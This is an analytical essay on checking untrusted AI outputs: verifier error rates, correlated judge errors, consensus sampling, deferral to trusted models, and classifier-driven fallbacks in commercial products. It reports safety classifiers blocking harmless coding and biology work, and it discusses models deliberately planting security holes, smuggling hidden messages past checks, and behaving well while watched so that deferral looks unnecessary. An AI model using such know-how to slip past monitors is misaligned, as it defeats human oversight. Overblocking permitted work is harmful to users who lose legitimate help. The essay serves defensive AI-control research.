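A stronger model makes fewer errors, but the check may catch a smaller share of them. In Iyengar's analysis of HumanEval+, the original tests accepted 1.5 per cent of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 per cent of those from GPT-4o. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that accepted programs are wrong more often when they come from weaker models, because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. For example, if the weak model were right 10 per cent of the time and the strong one 90 per cent, then at those acceptance rates about 12 per cent of the weak model's accepted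 programs would be wrong, compared with about 3 per cent of the strong model's.

Operators should remeasure a check's miss rate for each new model. Adjusting the threshold may be enough for checks that produce scores, but pass-or-fail tests have no threshold to adjust. Iyengar used 19 scoring models to compare a larger and a smaller Llama model. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller one's. After he set separate thresholds so that 90 per cent of each Llama model's correct answers passed, only nine did, about what chance would produce.

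### Whether draws are independent

The formulas above are exact for a single task if every draw comes from the same distribution and the check's result depends only on the output. They can be badly wrong when applied to rates averaged over many tasks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, solves the mathematics problems in one of Iyengar's data sets 27 per cent of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten draws would produce at least one correct answer for 96 per cent of them. The real figure is 61 per cent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

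False alarms can cluster in the same way. A check with a 5 per cent false alarm rate might have a 5 per cent chance of rejecting each correct output, whatever the task. Three false alarms in a row would then occur about once in 8,000 tasks, and redrawing would solve the problem almost completely. Alternatively, the check might reject every correct output on one task in 20, and redrawing would not help on those tasks. Distinguishing the two cases requires more than one draw per task.

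Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, looked for such clusters by drawing eight answers to each of 24,998 mathematics problems from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Automatic rules compared each answer with a reference. The correlation between the check's errors on answers to the same problem was 0.53, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 would mean that the check was wrong about all eight answers or none. A standard formula from survey research converts this into an equivalent number of independent draws:

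8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7

If false alarms in the 5 per cent example had the same correlation, a correct output drawn after a first false alarm would have a 55 per cent chance of setting off another.

Part of the clustering appears to come from the form of the answer. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units and 0.09 for answers followed by stray spaces, but about 0.66 for intervals and 0.69 for square roots. A model tends to write the answer to a given problem in the same form each time, so a rule that cannot parse that form will fail repeatedly. Xin did not separate this effect from the difficulty of the problems, and the figures apply to a small model and simple rules. Either cause makes the next verdict likely to repeat the error, so the distinction matters little to an operator deciding whether to resample.

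Retries in coding products also don't match the formulas, because the agent learns why the check blocked its action and draws its next action from a different distribution. These retries may do better than the formulas predict. Iyengar adds that near-identical answers to the same task may bias his predictions, especially with many draws. If a model acts harmfully on purpose, its draws may not be independent at all, as the formulas assume they are.

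### Adding more checks

An operator could instead run several checks on each draw, but this takes more compute, and different checks often make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined how eight language models judged 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A third of these answers were judged correct by at least six of the eight models.

Taking a majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges, instead of making one call, hardly changed the system's success rate. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent, and the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1 to 95.5 per cent. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' errors were less correlated, and nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Success rose by 1.2 percentage points with four draws per question and by 4.8 points with 64. In general,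 extra calls raise the highest achievable success rate only if they reduce the number of wrong answers accepted for each correct one.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much the judges on a panel share errors. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. If two checks each missed 10 per cent of harmful actions and their misses had the same correlation, 4.5 per cent of harmful actions would get past both, compared with 1 per cent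 if the misses were independent.

The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8 per cent of the time. If the judges had been independent, with the same error rates, their majority would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. Kohli found that shared difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about an item, explained only 6.8 per cent of this gap. The task may exaggerate the problem, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen and the sample deliberately included many items on which they disagreed. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be defensible readings.

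Other work suggests that choosing different models helps only somewhat. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten judges comparing pairs of answers provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models make more similar errors when they share a developer or base architecture, and when they are more accurate. Replacing weak checks with strong ones may therefore lower each check's miss rate while making the misses overlap more.

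Some evidence from recent models points the other way. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compares Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges of agents' work against written criteria. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1 per cent on research tasks and 20.6 per cent on coding tasks. This low overlap does not establish that the errors are independent. If overlap means shared errors as a proportion of all errors made by either judge, two independent judges that were each wrong 10 per cent of the time would overlap by only about 5 per cent.

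The three models made different kinds of mistakes on coding tasks. GPT-5.4 often raised false alarms by treating optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes missed bad work by overlooking missing steps. Adding a strict judge to a permissive one could therefore catch more bad work. Resampling could offset the extra false alarms, but only on tasks where the model can produce a version that both judges accept.

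## Accepting only outputs that several models would produce

The checks described so far all need to recognise a bad output, but some harms may be undetectable. A program can contain a security hole that no practical review would find, and a picture can carry a hidden message in its pixels. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai (2025) presents a method he developed with two cryptographers to limit such harms without detecting them. Software compares how likely several models were to produce the same output, which it can often calculate for generative models. If one model would produce the output often and another almost never, the software will probably discard the output and sample another.

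### The algorithm

The operator has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe on a given prompt, without knowing which. A model's *risk* is the probability that it produces a harmful output, and a safe model is one whose risk is very low. The operator also sets a limit of R rounds. In each round, the software

1. picks one of the k models at random and draws an output from it;
2. calculates the probability that each of the k models would produce that output;
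3. accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers, divided by the average of all k.

If R rounds pass without an acceptance, the system abstains.

When all the models are equally likely to produce an output, the software always accepts it. When at least s of them would never produce it, the software never does. Between these cases, a short calculation gives the result. Because the software picks the model at random, it draws an output y with a probability equal to the average over all k models. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels that average, so the chance that one round returns y is simply the average of the s smallest probabilities. The acceptance rate is the sum over all outputs:

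Z = Σ (average of the s smallest probabilities of y)

As in ordinary rejection sampling,

probability of abstention = (1 − Z)^R

The second guarantee limits harm:

risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

For any output, the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to it is no higher than the average over any s models, including the s safest. Each round therefore returns a harmful output with a probability no higher than the average risk of the s safest models, and over at most R rounds the total probability is no higher than R times that average.

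The factor R can also be understood as a number of answers. The procedure gives the same results as one in which the s safe models write R answers and the other models can influence only which of these, if any, the system returns. In the worst case, the other models pick the most harmful one. With R = 10 there are 11 possible choices, including abstention, so a malicious model can add at most log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits of its own information to each output, which is too little for a hidden message of any significant length.

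### Two models, one of them safe

With two models and s = 1, the average of the s smallest probabilities is just the smaller of the two:

Z = Σ min(p₁(y), p₂(y))

This is the *overlap* of the two distributions. It is 1 if the models behave identically and 0 if they would never produce the same output.

Suppose that two models can each write four programs for a task, and that one program has a hidden flaw. The numbers in this example are invented:

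| Output | Safer model | Other model | Accepted if drawn | Returned in one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 20% | 15% | 86% | 15% |
| Program B | 10% | 35% | 44% | 10% |
| Program C | 70% | 5% | 13% | 5% |
| Flawed program | 0.0001% | 45% | 0.0004% | 0.0001% |

The last column adds up to Z = 0.3, so with R = 10 rounds the system abstains 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8 per cent of the time. The other model alone would return the flawed program almost half the time. The guarantee limits the system's chance of returning it to ten times the safer model's, or ten in a million. The actual chance is about 3.2 in a million, because the system usually accepts an output well before the tenth round.

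Even with unlimited rounds, the risk could not exceed 1/Z times the safer model's, or 3.3 times here. The limit R matters because Z varies between prompts and the operator does not usually know it in advance. If Z were one in a million, unlimited redrawing could multiply the safer model's risk by a million. With a fixed R, the multiplier stays at ten or below, and the system almost always abstains.

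A tenfold increase in risk is acceptable only if the safer model's risk is tiny. Kalai notes that the guarantee means little for current models that users can talk into misbehaving perhaps 5 per cent of the time, because it would allow a rate of 50 per cent. He thinks it is more useful against harms that a well-behaved model would almost never cause by accident, such as hidden messages and deliberately planted security holes. If neither model is safe on a prompt, the guarantee offers little protection.

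### What agreement costs

The bound holds for any set of outputs, so it limits good answers as well as harmful ones. Suppose a weak trusted model solves a hard problem 1 per cent of the time and a strong untrusted model solves it 90 per cent of the time. With R = 10, the combined system can return a correct answer at most 10 per cent of the time, however good the strong model is. If the two models write correct solutions in the same way and share no wrong answers, Z is 0.01 and the system abstains on 90 per cent of attempts. A test that could recognise a correct solution would usually accept the strong model's first sample. Consensus sampling can't do this because it doesn't distinguish a correct answer that only one model could find from a harmful answer that only one model would produce.

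An operator who knows which model is safe could use that model alone, with no added risk and no abstention. The combined system may still solve more problems than the trusted model, as it does in this example (almost 10 per cent against 1 per cent). However, it is mainly useful when the operator believes that at least one model is safe but does not know which.

Choosing s = 1 makes the weakest assumption about safety, but it also means one unsafe model can make the system always abstain. This happens if that model gives zero probability to everything the others would write, because the smallest probability is then always zero.

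A safe majority prevents this. With three models, s = 2 and an overlap of 0.2 between the two safe ones, the second-smallest probability of any output is at least the smaller of the two safe models' probabilities, whatever the third model does. The average of the two smallest is at least half of that, so Z is at least 0.1. The system then abstains at most 35 per cent of the time with R = 10, and at most 1 per cent with R = 44. This requires the stronger assumption that two of the three models are safe, and it puts a larger multiplier on their risk.

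The guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time. At ten in a million per prompt, the risk over 1,000 prompts could reach 1 per cent, and the 3.5 bits per output could add up to a 3,500-bit message. Extending the method to agents, whose later prompts depend on their earlier actions, remains an open problem.

### How much real models overlap

Consensus sampling grew out of work on copyright. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) split a training set in two so that each protected work appeared in only one half, and trained a model on each half. Their combined model produces each output with a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. This is consensus sampling with s = 1 and no limit on rounds. The combined model rarely produces a memorised passage, because the model that wasn't trained on it is extremely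 unlikely to write it by chance.

Vyas and colleagues measured the overlap between two language models trained on separate parts of the same collection of web text. Their figures correspond to a typical next-token overlap of roughly 80 to 85 per cent for models with 350 million parameters, and roughly 60 to 70 per cent for models with 125 million. These overlaps are high for a single token, but small differences accumulate. Even at 85 per cent per token, multiplying the overlaps across 100 tokens gives less than one in a million. That estimate is pessimistic for whole texts, because one model may give a higher probability to one word and the other model to the next, and these differences partly cancel out. Even so, the overlap of independently trained models can shrink exponentially with length.

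The improvement with size is encouraging, but both models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers said larger ones needed study. The two models in each pair also had the same design and training method. A strong untrusted model and a weak trusted one would probably differ more.

This requirement should reduce usefulness less when answers are short and constrained. If two models must answer yes or no, their output distributions overlap to the extent that the models agree, and many shell commands have only a few sensible forms. But a patch of several hundred lines can be written in so many ways that two good programmers would almost never write the same one. One suggestion for longer work is to have a small model write every answer, with short hints from different large models. The distributions would then all stay close to the small model's own, although this might limit the quality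 of the work.

The operator could also relax the rule. In an image experiment, Vyas and colleagues added many copies of two pictures to a standard training set, so that the copies made up about 2 per cent of it. A model trained on the full set often reproduced both pictures. The filter rejected an image if this model was more than 2⁵⁰⁰ times as likely to produce it as either of two models trained on separate halves of the data. It discarded only 3.5 per cent of images, and a sample of 2,000 accepted images contained neither picture. However, the formal guarantee still allowed the risk to rise by a factor of about 2⁵⁰¹. The researchers argue that even this guarantee may be meaningful for exact copies, because they put the chance of producing one by accident at around 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰. A harmful shell command has no such margin, because it is far shorter than an image and so more likely to be produced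 by accident.

Image generators like those in the experiment reach a picture through a long series of steps, and many different series can lead to the same picture. Adding up the probabilities of all these series was too difficult, so the researchers compared the probabilities of individual series instead. Language models that reason at length before answering should raise the same problem, because many lines of reasoning can end in the same answer. Another difficulty is that many commercial services do not give users the models' probabilities.

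Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, avoid abstention by mixing two models as the text is written. At each token, their method gives less weight to the model that has had more influence on the text so far. They made models with 7 billion parameters memorise sets of 3,000 examples by training them for 50 passes over each set. Mixing two such models reduced the copying of training text by a factor of more than 25, with no loss of quality in the stories and code tested. It also did better than applying the rule of Vyas and colleagues token by token, which ignored the text already written and let one model dominate. The method keeps the two models in balance on average but sets no fixed limit on risk comparable to R. The tests measured copying of memorised text, which differs from harm that a model causes on purpose.

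### Always returning an answer

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant, Reliable Consensus Sampling, that never abstains. Its first R rounds are the same as in consensus sampling. If all of them fail, the software shortlists up to s rejected outputs that came closest to acceptance. It then adds up the k − s largest probabilities for each one, which consensus sampling ignores because it uses only the s smallest, and returns the output with the highest total.

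The new guarantee has an extra term:

risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

where ρ is the probability that an output chosen from the shortlist is harmful. The paper calls the extra term negligible, because (1 − Z)^R shrinks towards zero as R grows. That is true only if R is large compared with 1/Z. In the example with Z = 0.3 and R = 10, the extra term is 2.8 per cent of ρ. Even if only 1 per cent of shortlisted outputs were harmful, it would be 280 in a million, compared with ten in a million for the first term. If R is large enough to make the extra term negligible, ordinary consensus sampling would hardly ever abstain anyway.

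The paper's experiments were far from that point. They used probabilities based on three Qwen models for the safe models, and altered versions of these to simulate unsafe ones. Each result combined 8,000 runs. The shares of runs that ended in each way were as follows, with the figures for unsafe models found by subtraction:

| Situation | Consensus: safe model | Consensus: abstained | Consensus: unsafe model | Reliable: safe model | Reliable: unsafe model |
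|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Half unsafe | 15.8% | 72.5% | 11.7% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Unsafe models collude | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

Since consensus sampling abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R, the factor that should have been negligible averaged between 0.72 and 0.83 in these tests.

The paper reports a fivefold improvement in safety, from an average of 12.6 per cent with consensus sampling to 77.4 per cent with the new method. It measures safety as the share of runs that return an answer from a safe model, so an abstention counts against safety just as an unsafe model's answer does. The new method returns an unsafe model's answer more often, in about 23 per cent of runs compared with 12 per cent. Among runs that return an answer, however, safe models supply 77 per cent of the answers with the new method, compared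 with about 52 per cent with consensus sampling. On these figures, an operator would prefer consensus sampling if they can tolerate abstention and the new method if they must always return an answer.

Neither comparison shows how much harm the methods prevent, because the experiments recorded which model wrote each answer but did not judge its content. Consensus sampling is designed to accept answers from unsafe models when safe models would be about as likely to write them.

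The paper also describes a feedback step in which the software excludes from similar tasks whichever model gave the highest probability to an answer that someone later judged unsafe. In the simulations, about 90 per cent of the models singled out this way were unsafe. This step requires someone to recognise the harm, so it cannot help with the undetectable harms for which Kalai proposed the method.

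## Deferral to a trusted model

Under consensus sampling, the strong model can contribute only answers that the safer model might also have written. Deferral gives the strong model more freedom, because an action that passes the check goes ahead even if the weaker, trusted model would never have proposed it. The operator has to decide how suspicious an action must be before the trusted model takes over.

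### The decision rule

Suppose an operator believes that a proposed action is harmful with probability q, and that the damage would be H if it is. Leaving harm aside, let U be the average value of the work if the untrusted model's action goes ahead, and T the average value if the trusted model does the job instead. Consulting the trusted model costs a fee C, which covers its computation and the delay. Then

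value of accepting = U − q × H

value of deferring = T − C

Deferring is worth more when T − C > U − q × H. If L = U − T is the value lost by using the weaker model, this becomes

defer if q × H > L + C

The break-even probability is (L + C)/H. For example, if a task is worth $50 on average when the untrusted model does it and $30 when the trusted model does, and the consultation fee is $1, then L + C is $21. The operator should defer when q is above 0.21 per cent if a harmful action would cause $10,000 of damage, or above 7 per cent if it would cause only $300. A false alarm under deferral costs L + C, so this sum replaces r in the earlier formula for the average cost of a check.

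Many checks only rank actions from less to more suspicious, so their scores can't be used directly as q. A score of 0.2 need not mean a 20 per cent chance of harm. An operator can convert scores to probabilities by counting how many past actions with similar scores were harmful, but this takes many harmful examples, and there may be none for a model that might act harmfully on purpose. In that case, the operator can work out what a proposed threshold assumes about the probability of harm. For example, if L + C is $21 and the possible damage is $10,000, never deferring makes sense only if the operator believes the probability of harm is below about one in 500 for every action.

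The rule also implies that using one threshold for all actions is wasteful. L is close to zero for a simple step such as renaming a file, so even slight suspicion justifies deferring it. The same suspicion may not justify deferring a difficult redesign that the trusted model would probably get wrong.

The trusted model can cause harm too. If it does so with probability qₜ and average damage Hₜ, the benefit of deferring is only the difference:

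defer if q × H − qₜ × Hₜ > L + C

In the old-branches example, the trusted model might misread the vague request in the same way, so deferring to it barely lowers the risk and the left-hand side is almost zero. Asking the user lowers the risk much more but makes C larger, which is worthwhile if the deletion would be permanent.

### Learning when to defer

Machine learning researchers have studied a closely related choice, usually where a person takes over. In an older approach, a classifier could decline to answer, for a fixed penalty, whenever its confidence was low. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) argued that the choice should also depend on who decides instead. They trained classifiers to account for an outside decision-maker's errors and biases when choosing which cases to pass on.

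Suppose a classifier is 70 per cent sure of its answer on each of two X-rays, and a radiologist would be right 95 per cent of the time on the first and 60 per cent on the second. A rule based only on the classifier's confidence treats the two alike. A better rule sends the radiologist only the first X-ray, which they are more likely than the classifier to read correctly.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to learn such a rule from examples. They add "defer" to the list of answers a classifier can give, and train it to minimise

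loss = −log P(correct answer) − e × log P(defer)

where e is 1 if the expert got the example right and 0 otherwise. The probabilities of all the answers and of deferring add up to 1, so the classifier can make deferral more likely only by making its own answers less likely. With enough data and a flexible enough classifier, the probability of each answer becomes proportional to the chance that it is correct, and the probability of deferring becomes proportional to the chance that the expert is correct. Choosing the most probable option then means deferring exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the classifier's best answer.

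This is the rule above without the harm term. In these studies the damage is a wrong answer, which U and T already include, so the rule becomes "defer if L + C is negative", meaning the expert must be better than the model by more than C. A trusted model is usually worse than the untrusted one, which makes L positive, so a system trained this way would almost never defer to it. Deferring to a weaker model makes sense only because of the possible harm, q × H.

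A deferral rule is harder to learn for deliberate harm than for ordinary mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag's method needs examples that show when the expert was right, and an operator can collect these for ordinary mistakes. For deliberate harm, the operator would need examples of the untrusted model causing it. If the model behaves well while the operator is collecting data, the system will learn that deferral is unnecessary.

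Later work deals with limits on how often a system can defer. Suppose a reviewer can handle 20 of the 1,000 actions an agent proposes each day. The best 20 to send are those with the largest net benefit, q × H − L − C. This is equivalent to raising the fee by some amount λ until only 20 actions qualify:

defer if q × H > L + C + λ

If actions arrive one at a time, nobody knows the right λ in advance. If λ is too low, the reviewer's time runs out before the most dangerous action arrives, and if it is too high, some of that time goes unused. *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints* (Reid, Sühr and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a contextual bandit, a problem in which a system learns by making choices and usually sees only the result of the option it chose. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) also allows the set of available experts to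 change.

Such partial feedback can hide mistakes in a deferral rule. If a system always defers a certain kind of command, the operator never finds out whether the untrusted model would have used it safely. Bandit methods solve this by occasionally trying the option that currently looks worse, but here that would mean running suspicious actions to see what happens. Instead, an operator could have people review a random sample of the deferred actions without running them. This uses some of the reviewing budget and works only for harms that people can recognise.

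### What it costs to defer 5 per cent of tasks

Suppose the untrusted model solves 80 per cent of tasks, the trusted model solves 50 per cent, and the check sends 5 per cent of tasks to the trusted model. If those tasks are typical, the system solves

0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 50% = 78.5%

The loss is 1.5 percentage points, or about 2 per cent of the untrusted model's usefulness. The calculation treats the deferred tasks as a random sample, however, and a check does not pick tasks at random. The same 5 per cent can give very different results:

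| What the deferred tasks are like | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Only the untrusted model can solve them | 75% |
| A typical mix | 78.5% |
| Both models solve them, or neither does | 80% |
| Only the trusted model can solve them | 85% |

The last row is unlikely when the trusted model is weaker on all kinds of tasks. The first row is plausible for a check that flags unusual or technically advanced work, since a weaker model is most likely to fail on such work. In that case deferral is no better than abstention, which would also give 75 per cent. With a typical mix, abstention would give 76 per cent, so the trusted model recovers 2.5 percentage points.

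The break-even suspicion also changes. Each deferral loses an average of 0.3 solved tasks with a typical mix, and one in the worst case. If one harmful action is as bad as failing 100 tasks and the fee is negligible, an operator should defer when suspicion exceeds 0.3 per cent in the typical case and 1 per cent in the worst case.

### The fallback in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, requests flagged by its classifiers went to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model. The classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one (distillation). Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious, expecting them to flag some harmless requests. In its early data, fewer than 5 per cent of sessions involved a fallback to Opus 4.8.

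Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a switch. The app shows which model answered and, as with Opus 5, keeps the weaker model selected. Changing back may not help, because the original request is still in the conversation and can set off the classifiers again. If users turn off automatic switching, a flag pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose another model.

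Because the switch lasts, one flag can lead to more than one weaker answer. If the tenth of 20 requests triggers the classifier and the user doesn't switch back, the weaker model answers 11 of the 20. L in the decision rule should then include the loss on all 11.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that software using Fable 5 through the company's programming interface (API) instead receives a refusal by default, though the developer can set it up to retry the request on another model. In the terms used here, the API abstains unless the developer arranges for deferral.

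How often the fallback occurs depends heavily on the type of task. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, evaluated Fable 5 before its release with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. It recorded fallbacks on about 8 per cent of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, and most of those fallbacks were on science questions. The rate was 9 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but only 2 per cent on GDPval-AA, which consists of realistic office work.

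These figures are compatible with Anthropic's 5 per cent, which is a share of sessions. A session can include many requests, and most people ask fewer questions about toxicology than a science test contains. For the next version, Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reported that the fallback models wrote about 4 per cent of the output tokens in its index. This is not directly comparable with the June figure of 8 per cent, which is a share of tasks and includes any task in which a fallback model wrote something.

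On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 scored 53 per cent with the fallback answers included, a little over 7 points more than Opus 4.8. The flagged questions, 9 per cent of the total, went to Opus 4.8. If they were typical of the exam, deferring them lowered the score by roughly 0.7 points. The true loss could be larger, because most of the flagged questions were in science, where the two models may differ more than in other subjects.

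### Two ways of scoring a fallback answer

Someone who tests a model like this has to decide what to do with the answers the other model supplied. If the tester counts them, the score describes the whole system, including deferral. If the tester counts every refusal as a failure, the score describes a system that abstains. Artificial Analysis used the former method. Vals AI, another testing company, has reported results both ways:

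| Model and test | Fallback answers counted | Counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5.1, Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |

The Fable 5.1 figures come from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The Fable 5 scores with fallback answers match those in Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) to within a hundredth of a point. The stricter Fable 5 scores come from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Only differences within a row are meaningful, because the tests differ in content and difficulty.

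Counting Fable 5's refusals as wrong, rather than having Opus 4.8 answer those questions, hardly changes the results on the Vals Index, which covers a broad range of professional work. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science questions, it moves Fable 5 from second place to 94th. With deferral, Opus 4.8 supplied about two-fifths of the correct answers on GPQA Diamond, answering 37.6 per cent of all the questions correctly in Fable 5's place. Fable 5 refused at most 44.4 per cent of the questions, since that is the share counted as wrong or refused under the stricter method, so Opus 4.8 was right on at least about 85 per cent of the questions it received. Deferral therefore lost very little on this test, far less than abstention would have.

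Deferral recovered less on the other two tests. On Terminal-Bench, which measures how well agents work at a computer's command line, Fable 5.1 needed help from a fallback model on 23 of 267 tasks. The difference between the two scores corresponds to 16 successes on those tasks, or 70 per cent, compared with 86 per cent on the remaining tasks. SRE Bench is named after site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. A fallback model took part in 195 of its 262 tasks, and about 32 of those succeeded, or 16 per cent, compared with 42 per cent of the tasks that Fable 5.1 handled alone.

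The lower success rates have at least three possible explanations: the fallback model may be weaker, the flagged tasks may be harder, or taking over another model's half-finished work may cause problems. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, helps a little to separate them. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks that it completed without a switch, and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8 per cent of what appear to be the same tasks. That suggests that using the weaker model alone lowers the pass rate by about 7 points. The pass rate was 17.6 per cent on the tasks that Fable 5's safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, so those tasks don't appear to have been much harder for Opus 4.8.

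The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of the tasks in that test, but a simple average gives its combined pass rate of 22.0 per cent only if about 15 per cent switched. The evaluators may have counted or weighted the tasks differently.

Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* is closer to an experiment, because it compares the model before and after a change to its classifiers. Anthropic had suspended access to Fable 5 for a time, and the version that returned had a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged more harmless coding and debugging. On Mercor's own APEX-SWE test, which covers software engineering, the score fell by about 10 points to 54.8 per cent. Opus 4.8 alone scored 45.3 per cent.

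Nearly all of the loss was in debugging from the records of running systems, where the score fell from 69.7 to 50.3 per cent. The score on tasks that involved connecting pieces of software fell by only 2 points, and the score on APEX-Agents, which covers professional services, barely changed, from 43.6 to 43.3 per cent. If the classifier had flagged software tasks at random and Opus 4.8 had done each flagged task from the start, the classifier would have had to flag about half of all the software tasks to cause a 10-point fall. It may instead have flagged fewer tasks, most of which Opus 4.8 could not solve, as in the worst case above. Mercor attributes the drop to the classifier, but other changes to the model or its settings could have contributed.

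None of these tests compares the system with the untrusted model working unchecked, which is the baseline for usefulness. That comparison would require running Mythos 5 on the same tasks, which outside testers could not do because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

### Reducing the false alarms

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. On 7 August 2026, it announced an update that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in its own testing. Anthropic had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should flag, describing harmless uses in more detail with advice from experts, and then retrained the classifier. By then, flagged biology requests went to Claude Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8.

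The update probably recovered less than 85 per cent of the lost usefulness. It mainly affected student biology and everyday health questions, such as how to read a laboratory result. A slightly weaker model can answer most of these well, so each fallback lost little. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research. The remaining fallbacks are therefore the most likely to affect work where the stronger model matters.

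Tests of Fable 5.1 by LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, are consistent with this. On one test, SpatialBench-Verified, the model refused 16.8 per cent of the time when it ran inside Claude Code and 49.3 per cent when it ran inside Pi, another program for running agents. Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on most tests. An operator therefore cannot assume that a false alarm rate measured in one program will hold in another, even with the same model and task.

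The reduction in cybersecurity fallbacks came with Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. MacRumors (2026) applies the figure to users of Claude Code and calls it a reduction in false positives. Axios also reports 85 per cent fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, which probably refers to the August change rather than a further one.

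The two descriptions of the 60 per cent figure are not equivalent. If 30 of every 100 interventions had been justified and all 30 remained, removing 60 interventions would remove 60 of the 70 false alarms, or 86 per cent. The 60 per cent figure also comes from news reports of Anthropic's claims, so it is less certain than the 85 per cent figure the company published for biology.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on Fable 5.1, supports the direction of the change. Anthropic used a language model to pick out purely defensive sessions, such as those fixing known security holes, in a sample of real traffic from older models. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5 had, though still more than Opus 5. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin than for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is more capable of cyberattacks. This is consistent with the decision rule,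 in which a larger H lowers the level of suspicion at which the system should defer.

Part of the improvement came from a policy change. Fable 5.1 allows users to search source code for security holes, because this mostly helps defenders. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need. Allowing a type of request removes the interventions on those requests without making the classifier better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

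Anthropic tested the classifiers on its evaluations of offensive hacking, a kind of request that remains blocked, and they consistently flagged the tasks. Fable 5.1 therefore performed almost the same on them as Opus 4.8, the fallback model. Z is close to 0 in that field, because the fallback model does nearly all the work, but close to 1 in most others, so an average fallback rate doesn't show how much deferral varies by field.

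### OpenAI's rerouting

OpenAI used a similar arrangement for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own safety rules. Automated classifiers screened for suspicious activity, and the system sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no number to compare with Anthropic's figures.

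The rerouting initially applied partly to whole accounts. A user whose account the system had flagged could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity and joining a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Wrongly flagging an account may affect all of a programmer's later work, including tasks unrelated to security, so L can be far larger than for a single request. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. The identity check also reduces the loss from false alarms, because it gives the system information about the user that the request doesn't contain and so lowers q for people with a legitimate reason to ask.

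### Why misuse is a different case

Anthropic and OpenAI built these fallbacks to stop users from misusing a capable model. Deferral from an untrusted model addresses harm that the model itself might intend, so the substitute is chosen for a different reason. In the decision rule, the benefit of deferring is q × H − qₜ × Hₜ. A trusted model lowers the probability of harm (qₜ), because its operators believe it is unlikely to act harmfully on purpose. The fallback models in these products instead lower the damage (Hₜ), because they can give a malicious user less help.

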